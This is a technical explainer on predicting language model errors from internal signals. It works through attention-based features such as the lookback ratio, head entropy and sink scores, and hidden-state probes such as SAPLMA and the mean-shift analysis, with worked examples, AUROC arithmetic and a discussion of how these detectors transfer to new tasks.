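# Attention features and hidden-state probes as predictors of language model error: which transfer to new tasks, and why

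## What is being predicted, and from what?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It writes false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers often cannot tell from the text alone that an answer is wrong. Some researchers therefore look for signs of error in the intermediate numbers the model computes as it writes, some of which differ on average between right and wrong answers. An error detector turns such numbers into one risk score per answer.

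Much of the work studies two kinds of detector. One uses attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token. The other uses hidden states, the vectors that hold what the model has computed about a token so far. Either kind can do well on new questions from the dataset that supplied its training labels. The harder test is transfer, which means using the detector, without retraining, on a dataset, task or model not used in its training. Both kinds also require someone to host the model and read its internals, which Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call white-box access in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. This rules out models that a company offers only through a text interface.

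### One token through one layer

Suppose a model is given the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" and the question "When did the bridge open?", and has started its reply with "In". To choose the next word, it passes "In" through a stack of layers (32 in a small model such as Llama-2-7B). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

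The token starts as a vector, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it. A hidden state is the value of the vector after a given layer.

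A layer has two blocks. The attention block comes first and consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector for "In" by a learned matrix to get a *query*, and the vector for every token so far by a second learned matrix to get a *key* for each.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query. This gives one raw score s_j per token.
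3. It applies a function called softmax, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k), which turns the scores into attention weights. These are never negative and sum to 1. With only three tokens in play, and scores of 2 for "1932", 1 for "bridge" and 0 for "opened", the weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It uses a third matrix to turn each token's vector into a *value*, adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and uses a fourth matrix to bring the sum back to the length of the residual stream.

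The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream. The feed-forward block then takes only the updated vector for "In" as input, passes it through two matrices with a non-linear function between them, and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "1932" has the highest probability.

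If the document gave the year as 1923 instead, the head could still put about 0.67 of its weight on the year, since a year would still be in the same place. But the value it carries over would differ, and so would the hidden state. The basic difference between the two kinds of detector is that one uses attention weights, which show where a head drew information from, while the other uses hidden states, which contain the information itself. More generally, Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of tokens a head moves information from as "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes the result.

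Attention weights and hidden states are not fully separate, because a layer's queries and keys are computed from the hidden states of the layer below. Someone with every token's hidden states and the model's matrices could recompute every attention weight, but could not recover the hidden states from the attention weights. The weights also don't show how much information a head moves. A head can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is tiny and so move almost nothing, which is why Ferrando and colleagues warn against relying on the weights alone. Nor do a layer's attention weights directly reflect its own feed-forward block, which several researchers liken to a memory from which the model retrieves stored facts. An attention feature, meaning a number computed from attention weights alone, therefore leaves out much of the information in the hidden states. Two common examples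 are the lookback ratio, which compares a head's attention to the supplied text with its attention to the reply so far, and head entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Researchers disagree about whether discarding this information helps or hurts prediction on a new task.

### Two ways to be wrong

Papers on this subject often use the single word "hallucination" for two different targets.

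The first target is contextual hallucination, output that the text given to the model does not support. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where, according to the document, they took place, and the model answers Paris. This answer is a contextual hallucination even though it is true. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines hallucination as ungrounded output, whether or not it is false.

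The other target is answer correctness, meaning whether the answer matches a reference answer. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) give the example of a parent who has 500 mg aspirin tablets and asks about giving one to a feverish patient who weighs 24 kg. The model replies that half a tablet is right, since the standard dose is 10–15 mg per kilogram. The model read the weight correctly, and its arithmetic is correct (the dose range is 240 to 360 mg). The answer is still dangerous, because the weight indicates a child, and doctors avoid giving aspirin to feverish children due to the risk of Reye's syndrome.

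In the Olympics example, "Paris" is correct but unsupported by the document, while "Mars" is supported but incorrect. A detector that measures how heavily the attention heads draw on the document would, if it worked perfectly, flag "Paris" and pass "Mars", which is the wrong result for someone who wants to know where the Games were held. With no document, as in a trivia quiz, such a detector has little to measure except the use of the question. A detector that measures whether the model has learned a fact well might instead pass "Paris", which is the wrong result if the user asked what the document says. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for this possibility. It pairs each question with two nearly identical contexts, only one of which contains the key information, and looks for correct answers given without that information, which may come from the model's stored knowledge.

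The mismatch may show up in real measurements. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a version of the lookback ratio separated good summaries of news from bad ones but did not separate true from false answers in a factual benchmark, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) caution that a method that detects one type of failure may not detect others.

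How much the targets overlap depends on the dataset. Ostmeier and colleagues use five. In HotpotQA, the supplied passages contain the answer, so an answer that departs from them will usually also be incorrect. TriviaQA supplies no passage, and MATH requires the model to derive the answer. A single "correctness" score across the five therefore mixes failures of reading, recall and reasoning.

Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently, so the same sentence can receive opposite labels in two papers. CH-Wang and colleagues call a statement "extrinsic" if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Agnimo and colleagues call anything unsupported by the supplied text "intrinsic" and reserve "extrinsic" for claims that the training data should have supported but did not.

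A detector learns to predict whichever labels it is trained on, and those labels are imperfect. Exact matching against a reference marks a correct paraphrase as wrong. A second language model acting as judge handles paraphrase better, but Kang and colleagues note that it has its own biases.

### From internal numbers to a risk score

The usual tool is logistic regression. Given a list of numbers h describing a token or an answer, it computes

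p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each input number, b is a constant, and σ maps any total to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the input numbers are 1.0 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and b = −0.5, then the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the classifier gives a 73% chance of error. Training adjusts w and b until the classifier assigns high probabilities to the actual labels of the training examples.

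A hidden-state probe is such a classifier with a hidden state as its input. CH-Wang and colleagues use this formula to predict, token by token, whether the model has strayed from its source. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use the same formula with lookback ratios in place of the hidden state. When the two types of detector share a classifier in this way, any difference in their results has to come from what goes in. (Some scores skip the classifier. A training-free score applies a fixed formula, such as an average over all heads, and needs no labelled examples.)

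A successful probe shows only that a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates correlates with error in this data. It doesn't show that the model uses that sum, or that the sum tracks error itself. If most of the wrong answers in the training set concern medieval history, a weighted sum that detects medieval history will also predict error in that set.

### Scoring a detector by counting pairs

Nearly all comparisons in this field use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one.

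Suppose a detector scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs. The table shows whether the wrong answer has the higher score in each pair.

| | Right, 0.7 | Right, 0.3 | Right, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, 0.9** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Wrong, 0.6** | no | yes | yes |
| **Wrong, 0.4** | no | yes | yes |

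Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Some papers multiply by 100, so this would appear as 77.8. A detector can score below 0.5, which means it orders more pairs wrongly than correctly. This can happen when a classifier is applied to data unlike its training set.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves it at 0.78, but a rule that flags every score above 0.5 would then flag nothing. A detector can therefore keep its AUROC on a new dataset and still need a new threshold, which usually takes some labelled examples to find. AUROC also ignores how common errors are. This makes it easier to compare datasets, but it means AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get when errors are rare.

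In a test as small as the one above, a single pair changes the result by 0.11. Real test sets contain hundreds or thousands of answers, which reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. Agnimo and colleagues estimate it by resampling their test set 1,000 times with replacement and recomputing the score each time. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 means little without a check like this.

### What can change when a detector moves

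In-distribution testing uses held-out examples from the training dataset. Any other test involves a shift, and papers use "transfer" for shifts of very different severity.

A *new dataset of the same task* is the mildest change. Chuang and colleagues train a detector on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and apply it to XSum, another summarisation dataset. A *new task* is a bigger change, as when they apply the detector trained on those summaries to answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions with supporting documents. The instruction and the form of the answers both change, and errors become less common. Llama-2-7B-Chat got about half of the summaries right but 68% of the questions.

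A *new prompt* keeps the questions and the model the same and changes only the wording around the questions. Kang and colleagues point out that different phrasings of one task lead to different response behaviour, and adding or removing words also changes what the heads can attend to.

A *new model* raises a more basic problem, because the predictor's inputs no longer correspond to those it was trained on. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that one could rotate all its coordinates, and the matrices that read and write them to match, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one model to correspond to coordinate 17 in another. Attention heads are identifiable units, but they have no natural counterparts across models either. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and the 13B version has 1,600,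 so Chuang and colleagues had to fit a mapping between the two sets before they could transfer their detector.

The target may also change, from contextual hallucination to correctness. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that every reported score is a property of the detector and benchmark together, and that scores from two benchmarks are comparable only when their labels, units, metrics and examples are sufficiently alike. A drop from 0.85 on one dataset to 0.75 on another could mean that the detector failed to transfer, or that the second dataset is harder for any detector, including one trained on it.

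### Who wrote the answer

Some studies label answers that the model wrote itself. Others have the model read benchmark answers written by a person or another program. CH-Wang and colleagues collected both kinds, which they call organic and synthetic, respectively. For one synthetic set, they kept the human-written replies but altered the sources behind them. For example, they changed a source to rank Elvis among the least well-known musicians, contradicting a reply that called him one of the most famous musicians of the century.

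A token's hidden states depend on the tokens up to that point, not on who chose them, so running a stored answer back through the model that wrote it recovers the original internal states, apart from rounding differences. Agnimo and colleagues do this, which they call teacher forcing, with answers that human annotators had already labelled. Those labels would not have applied to newly generated answers.

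When a model writes, it gives each token it chooses a reasonable probability, but an edited sentence supplied to it may contain a word it would hardly ever have produced. A detector trained on such sentences could learn to spot the unlikely word instead of the model's own mistakes. Belikova and Rykov warn that synthetic benchmarks may carry traces of how they were built, and that success on them may not carry over to natural errors. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic errors did worse on natural errors than probes trained on natural ones. But they also ran answers written by a 13-billion-parameter model through its 7- and 70-billion-parameter relatives, and probes trained on those relatives detected errors about as well as probes trained on the model that wrote the answers. This suggests that at least part of what a probe detects is available to a model that only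 reads the answer.

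## How is an error signal computed from attention patterns?

For each head, the attention weights form a triangular table called an attention map. Each row holds the weights that one token places on itself and on every token before it. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a text of 200 tokens produces about 20 million weights. Logistic regression needs a much shorter input, with the same length for every answer. Most methods reduce each row to one number, average these numbers over the tokens of interest, and then combine the heads. They differ mainly in how they reduce the row.

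### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues based the lookback ratio on the hypothesis that a model strays from its source when it attends less to the source and more to its own words. Suppose the prompt has N tokens and the model has written t − 1 tokens so far. For one head at one step:

A(context) = (sum of the weights on the N context tokens) / N

A(new) = (sum of the weights on the t − 1 generated tokens) / (t − 1)

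lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Both A terms are averages per token, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text scores 0.5 however long the prompt is. A higher ratio means the head attends more heavily to the context. "Context" here covers the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, as Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) point out in *AggTruth*.

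Each step therefore yields one ratio per head. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span of text and use the averages as inputs to logistic regression. The spans are either stretches that GPT-4o has already marked as supported or unsupported, or eight-token windows that slide along the answer. A window counts as hallucinated if any part of it is. Windows are harder to classify because they can mix supported and unsupported text, but a detector that runs while the model is writing has no marked spans to use.

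This procedure has an off-by-one problem. A head computes its weights before the model picks the next token, so the ratio at that step would be the same whichever token the model picked, and it really describes the previous token. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token with the attention map from the following step, when the model reads that token back. This correction replaces only one row in an eight-token window, so it matters most for short spans.

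Papers also differ in which tokens' attention they put in the numerator of the ratio. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses the generated tokens, which turns a ratio of 0.67 into 0.33. A trained classifier learns the opposite sign, but anyone comparing published averages has to check which version each paper uses.

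### Head entropy

Unlike the lookback ratio, head entropy ignores where the attention goes. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, an earlier version of *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, compute it for each head and token as

H2 = −log Σ p²,

where the p are the weights in one row. The sum Σp² is the chance that two tokens drawn at random, in proportion to their weights, turn out to be the same token. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the sum is 1 and the entropy is 0. If it spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, the sum is 1/n and the entropy is log n. This makes 1/Σp² a convenient reading of how many tokens the head is effectively using. The maximum rises with the length of the text.

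H2 belongs to the family of Rényi entropies, H_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α). As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the more familiar Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p. H2 and Shannon entropy can differ a lot on the same row. If a head puts half its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over 500 more, it is using about 4 tokens by H2 and about 45 by Shannon entropy, because squaring makes the small weights almost vanish. Ostmeier and colleagues chose α = 2 for its link to the gradient of the softmax function, not for this effect.

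They then average each head's entropy over one section of the text: the question, the model's written reasoning, or the answer. The mean worked slightly better than the maximum or minimum in most of their tests, and much better in one. With Qwen3-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.95 for the mean, 0.87 for the maximum and 0.73 for the minimum. Entropy needs no generated tokens, so it also works on the question alone, where the lookback ratio is undefined.

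This gives one number per head, from 448 for Qwen3-1.7B to 4,096 for Qwen3-32B. Two methods turn these numbers into a score. The first, included in the later version of the paper, needs no training. It replaces each entropy with 1 − Σp², which rises and falls with the entropy, and averages over all heads. The second is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which minimises the usual prediction error plus λ Σ|w|, where w are the classifier's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier uses only some of the heads.

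### The same weights in a different order

Suppose a head is attending to four context tokens and two generated ones. The table gives three possible rows.

| Row | Context weights | Generated weights | Lookback ratio | Σp² | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

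In row A, the context weights average 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 and the generated weights average 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, so the ratio is 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67. The squared weights are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.245. Row B has the same six weights in a different order, with most of the attention on the model's own words. The ratio drops to 0.25, but the entropy stays the same because the order of the weights doesn't affect the sum. Row C has the same ratio as row A but concentrates attention on far fewer tokens (about 1.5, compared with about 4).

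So the location of attention and its spread are different information, and neither can replace the other. A shift in a head's attention from the source to the model's own output could leave head entropy unchanged, and a narrowing from the whole passage to one word could leave the lookback ratio unchanged. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that location may be redundant once spread is known, since entropy alone predicted correctness about as well on familiar data. The scores don't establish this, because two classifiers with the same AUROC can catch different errors.

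### Other summaries of a row

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a row is from perfectly even attention. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. Even attention over T tokens gives each a weight of 1/T, so

KL = Σ p log(p / (1/T)) = Σ p log p + log T × Σ p = log T − H,

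where H is the Shannon entropy and the last step uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. For row A, log 6 is 1.79 and H is 1.58, which leaves a divergence of 0.21. Row B gives the same 0.21, and row C gives 1.29. For a fixed T this is just Shannon entropy with the sign reversed. If T varies it is not, since the weights of row A inside a 600-token text, with almost nothing on the other tokens, would score 4.81.

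van Dijk averages the divergence over the answer tokens and trains an L1 classifier, much as Ostmeier and colleagues do. The stated reasoning allows errors in both directions. Nearly even attention may mean that the model has no idea which token matters, while very concentrated attention may mean that it has confidently settled on a misleading one. If both happen, a single head's divergence has no fixed meaning, and the labelled examples have to determine its sign.

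Matys and colleagues keep only the weights on the supplied passage, leaving out the instructions, the question and the answer so far. They try four summaries:

- *Sum* is the total weight on the passage. If the first three context tokens in the table were the passage and the fourth belonged to the question, row A would score 0.7 and row B 0.25.
- *Entropy* is the spread of attention within the passage. To make the weights sum to 1, they add one extra entry for everything outside the passage (0.3 in row A), which means that some information about location survives.
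- *CosSim* is the average cosine similarity between a head's passage weights and those of the other heads in its layer. The idea is that heads become more alike when the model has no clear focus.
- *JS-Div* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, between one head and the average head of its layer.

The last two record how heads relate to each other, which the lookback ratio and head entropy do not. The sum drifts as the answer grows, because the passage makes up a smaller share of the text. To correct for this, Matys and colleagues propose giving the classifier that share as an extra input.

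### Single entries of the map

Some methods use only one weight from each row. Here is a complete attention map for a three-token text:

| Token being read | The | bridge | opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | | |
| **bridge** | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| **opened** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti et al., 2024) uses the diagonal of the attention map, which holds each token's weight on itself. Its attention score for a head is the average logarithm of these entries, here (log 1 + log 0.3 + log 0.3) / 3 = −0.80, and the scores of all heads in a layer are combined into one number. The score is motivated by the log-determinant of the map. Because the map is triangular, its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, so the score equals the log-determinant divided by the number of tokens. The score ignores everything off the diagonal, including how the remaining 0.7 of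 a row is divided between the source and the answer.

The formula needs no training, but it does require choosing a layer. The layers reported for three models were the 21st, the 19th and the 23rd, and Sriramanan and colleagues note that performance can vary widely from one layer to the next. At layer 21 of Llama-2-7B, the score had an AUROC of 0.72 on a set of human-annotated passages and 0.54 on news summaries that the same model had written from a source.

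Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, look at the attention weight on the preceding token. They also describe the LLM-Check diagonal as this weight, which is accurate if each row is labeled by the token the model is about to write instead of the one it is reading. In one example, they ask Llama-3.1 8B what the king is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model writes "falcon". One head in layer 29 gives fairly high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight drops sharply.

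Their method, RAUQ, picks one such head in each layer without using labels. It takes the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token over the whole answer. It then computes a running confidence c for each token i:

c_i = α P_i + (1 − α) a_i c_{i−1},

where P_i is the probability the model gave the token, a_i is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and α balances the two terms. The first token's confidence is just its probability. Suppose α is 0.2 (the setting for models without chat training), the model gave a token a probability of 0.9, and the previous confidence was 0.6. With a weight of 0.5 the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, but with a weight of 0.1 it is only 0.23. The same token probability can therefore produce quite different confidences, and low confidence carries forward to later tokens. RAUQ averages −log c over the answer in each layer and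 takes the highest result from the middle third of the layers.

RAUQ also uses P_i, which comes from the model's output, so it is not a pure attention feature, and its attention part performs much worse alone than the full method. Vazhentsev and colleagues added the parts of their method to the LLM-Check score one at a time and measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when a user drops the most uncertain ones. The original score averaged 0.069 over twelve datasets. Leaving out the prompt tokens raised this to 0.101, and selecting heads raised it to 0.144. The full method, with token probabilities and the running confidence, reached 0.413.

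### The map as a graph

Another approach treats tokens as points and attention weights as links between them. Depending on the method, this may or may not capture much more of the map's structure than a row average does.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) gives a classifier the largest eigenvalues of the attention graph's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a diagonal matrix of each point's total link strength, minus the matrix of links. Its eigenvalues usually describe how well connected a graph is, but Binkowski and colleagues show that this Laplacian is triangular, so its eigenvalues are just its diagonal entries. Each one equals the average weight a token receives from itself and later tokens, minus its weight on itself.

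A token's sink score is the average weight it receives, computed from its column of the attention map. In the three-token example, "The" scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.77, "bridge" scores 0.20 and "opened" scores 0.30. Subtracting each token's diagonal entry from its score gives eigenvalues of −0.23, −0.10 and 0. The spectral method therefore uses only column averages and the diagonal, and doesn't measure longer chains of links.

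An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention but carries little meaning. The strongest sink is usually the token that marks the start of the text. Binkowski and colleagues' detector, SinkProbe, sorts each head's sink scores and gives the highest few to logistic regression. Sorting removes the record of which token each score came from. The strongest sinks are nearly always in the prompt, while the weaker ones are often in the answer, especially on arithmetic problems. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so more attention to a sink leaves less for other tokens. This ties sink scores to both the LLM-Check diagonal and the lookback ratio, so the successes of these features are not independent evidence.

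*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) measures how far the answer is from the prompt. It sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight, merges the prompt into a single point, and finds the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every answer token to that point, directly or through other answer tokens. Suppose the first answer token puts at most 0.4 on any prompt token, and the second puts at most 0.1 on any prompt token but 0.5 on the first answer token. The chosen links have lengths 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.1. The method averages this total over selected heads. Because it keeps only the strongest connection of each answer token, a token that attends weakly to the prompt can still add little to the total if it attends strongly to another answer token.

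Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, go beyond rows and columns by tracking closed loops of attention links across layers. They average the heads within each layer and keep only the strongest links. A technique called zigzag persistence then records the layers where each loop appears and disappears, and a classifier receives a summary of these lifetimes. Samaga and colleagues hypothesize that loops in factual answers last for many layers, while hallucinations produce many short-lived ones. They also suggest that some loops could be circular reasoning, but this is hard to take literally, because attention only runs backwards through the text and so information cannot travel around a loop within a layer.

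The method's best version reached an AUROC of 0.82 with Llama-2-7B on the annotated passages that Sriramanan and colleagues used, compared with 0.72 for the LLM-Check score. However, unlike LLM-Check, it learned from labelled examples. It also averages across heads, which loses information about which head produced which value.

### How much the choice of feature matters

Binkowski and colleagues compared seven attention-based detectors, not including head entropy, on 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets. All the tests were in-distribution. SinkProbe came first in 23 combinations, but in 20 of those it beat the next-best method by less than 1.5%, often less than the variation between repeated splits of the data. Most of the trained detectors performed similarly.

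Letting a classifier weigh the heads improved the score more than changing the attention feature did. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the training-free LLM-Check score reached 0.67, while a classifier that received log-determinants of the same maps as separate inputs reached 0.79. Replacing the log-determinants with lookback ratios added 0.02, and replacing them with sink scores added 0.05.

A plain average probably does worse because a high value means different things in different heads. Ostmeier and colleagues found that high entropy predicts a correct answer in some heads and a wrong one in others, which they say their theory does not fully explain. Their training-free average scored 0.80 to 0.82 on three Qwen3 models but only 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B, while classifiers trained on the Llama model's entropies scored 0.74 to 0.88 on three question sets. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that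 averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid the difference between right and wrong answers.

Many attention heads evidently carry overlapping information, so quite different selections of heads can fit the same training set about equally well. When van Dijk removed the 50 most heavily weighted heads from a divergence classifier on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. A classifier that selects only a few heads therefore doesn't show that the signal is confined to them. With an L1 penalty, for example, the sink-score classifier for Llama-3.2-3B kept 38 of its 6,720 inputs on a set of arithmetic problems, but other inputs might have worked about as well. In-distribution scores give little reason to prefer one selection over another, even though some may hold up much better on a new task. Ostmeier and colleagues leave to future work which combinations generalise best.

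## How is an error signal read from hidden states?

A probe turns the thousands of numbers in a hidden state into one risk score. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect answers with labels for right and wrong, and run each one through the model.
2. Choose a layer, and choose which tokens' hidden states to keep from it.
3. Fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, to those hidden states and labels.
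4. Read the classifier's weight vector w as a direction in the space of hidden states.

Many researchers use only the hidden state of the answer's last token, since attention lets that token draw on everything before it. Others average the hidden states over the whole answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this and leaves out the passage and the question, because faithful and unfaithful answers about a passage share those tokens. CH-Wang and colleagues also tried a weighted average whose weights the probe learns, but it improved their ability to locate hallucinated spans only slightly.

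The direction in step 4 comes from the formula for logistic regression. The dot product w · h measures how far h lies along w, so two hidden states that lie equally far along w get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. In effect, the probe projects each hidden state onto a line and picks a cut-off point on it.

### From SAPLMA to linear probes

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, an influential early probe. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. For most topics, they took facts from a table and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to classify the statement as true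 or false from the hidden state of its last token.

Each test used a topic the network had not seen in training. With the best of five layers, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The same network got only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model.

Testing on a new topic is a mild test of transfer, since most of the statements follow similar templates. Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. At layer 20, the best layer for the original statements, accuracy fell to 60%, partly because the classifier labeled too many sentences as true. The AUROC was 0.72. Resetting the threshold with 30% of the new sentences raised accuracy to 66% at layer 20 and 71% at layer 28, which was then the best layer.

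Later researchers have often replaced the neural network with a linear classifier. One reason, given in *Grounding Probes*, is that a network with several layers can compute the target itself, which makes it hard to separate what the hidden state contains from what the probe adds. The extra layers also seem to improve prediction very little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of classifier on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01.

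The name SAPLMA no longer always refers to the original design. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it for a three-layer network like the original, while *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses it for logistic regression on the last token. SAPLMA scores from two papers may therefore come from different classifiers.

### Errors as a shift in the average hidden state

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) investigates what such a probe detects. The mean shift is the average hidden state of the wrong answers minus that of the right ones.

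Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, x and y. Right answers centre on (0, 0) and wrong answers on (2, 2), so the mean shift is (2, 2). Within each group the coordinates vary independently in bell curves, x with a standard deviation of 3 and y with a standard deviation of 1. Here are three ways to score an answer:

- *Use only the shift.* Position along the shift is proportional to x + y. This averages 4 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, but x adds a lot of noise. The AUROC is 0.81.
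- *Remove the shift.* This leaves only x − y, which averages 0 in both groups and has the same spread in both. The AUROC is 0.5.
- *Allow for the noise.* The score x + 9y relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate. The AUROC is 0.93.

The last score beats the first, even though nothing useful remains once the shift is removed. The last score, x + 9y, equals 5(x + y) − 4(x − y). On its own, x − y can't tell the groups apart, but it reflects the noise in x, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise in x + y.

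Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real hidden states. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the dialogue sets HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. All three supply both factual and hallucinated responses, so the models only had to read them. The table gives averages over the nine model-dataset pairs, using the last token at the best layer.

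| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift removed | 0.499 |
| Mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Mean shift, adjusted for noise | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Neural network | 0.952 |

The shift alone achieves 78% of the improvement over guessing that logistic regression achieves without a penalty. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts for noise, closes 73% of the gap between the shift alone and the best linear classifier. That classifier keeps its weights small with an L2 penalty, which adds λ Σw² to the prediction error. Without a penalty, a classifier can fit chance patterns, because each hidden state has about 4,000 coordinates and each dataset has only 4,000 to 20,000 examples.

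The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence than it looks that the shift dominates. Removing the shift gives right and wrong answers the same mean, and *LEACE* (2023) proves that when two groups have the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores its input. This holds for any convex loss, including the one logistic regression uses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that an optimally fitted logistic probe then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. A linear probe would therefore fail even if right and wrong answers still differed greatly in their spread. Lee and colleagues tested on held-out data, so their result was not strictly guaranteed, but almost any dataset would give something close to it. The neural network is better evidence because it could have used differences in spread or shape, yet it never differed from penalised logistic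 regression by more than 0.002.

They also built twelve more complex alternatives, such as one that tracks how hidden states change between layers. One applies only across datasets. The other eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, all below plain logistic regression. These were simplified designs for testing particular ideas, so the result doesn't show that every published system would also score lower. CLAP, a published method that learns how to combine layers, reached 0.928 on the same hidden states.

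Length alone scored at most 0.61, so the shift measures more than length. Some evidence, from one model on one dataset, suggests that the shift also affects what the model does. Lee and colleagues added multiples of the shift to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states during TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test. Pushing one way raised the score and pushing the other way lowered it, with a total range of 0.058, while ten random directions had no systematic effect.

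Lee and colleagues limit their claims to ready-made right and wrong answers. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe scored 0.943 on the ready-made answers. When they applied the mean shift from those answers to text the model wrote, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

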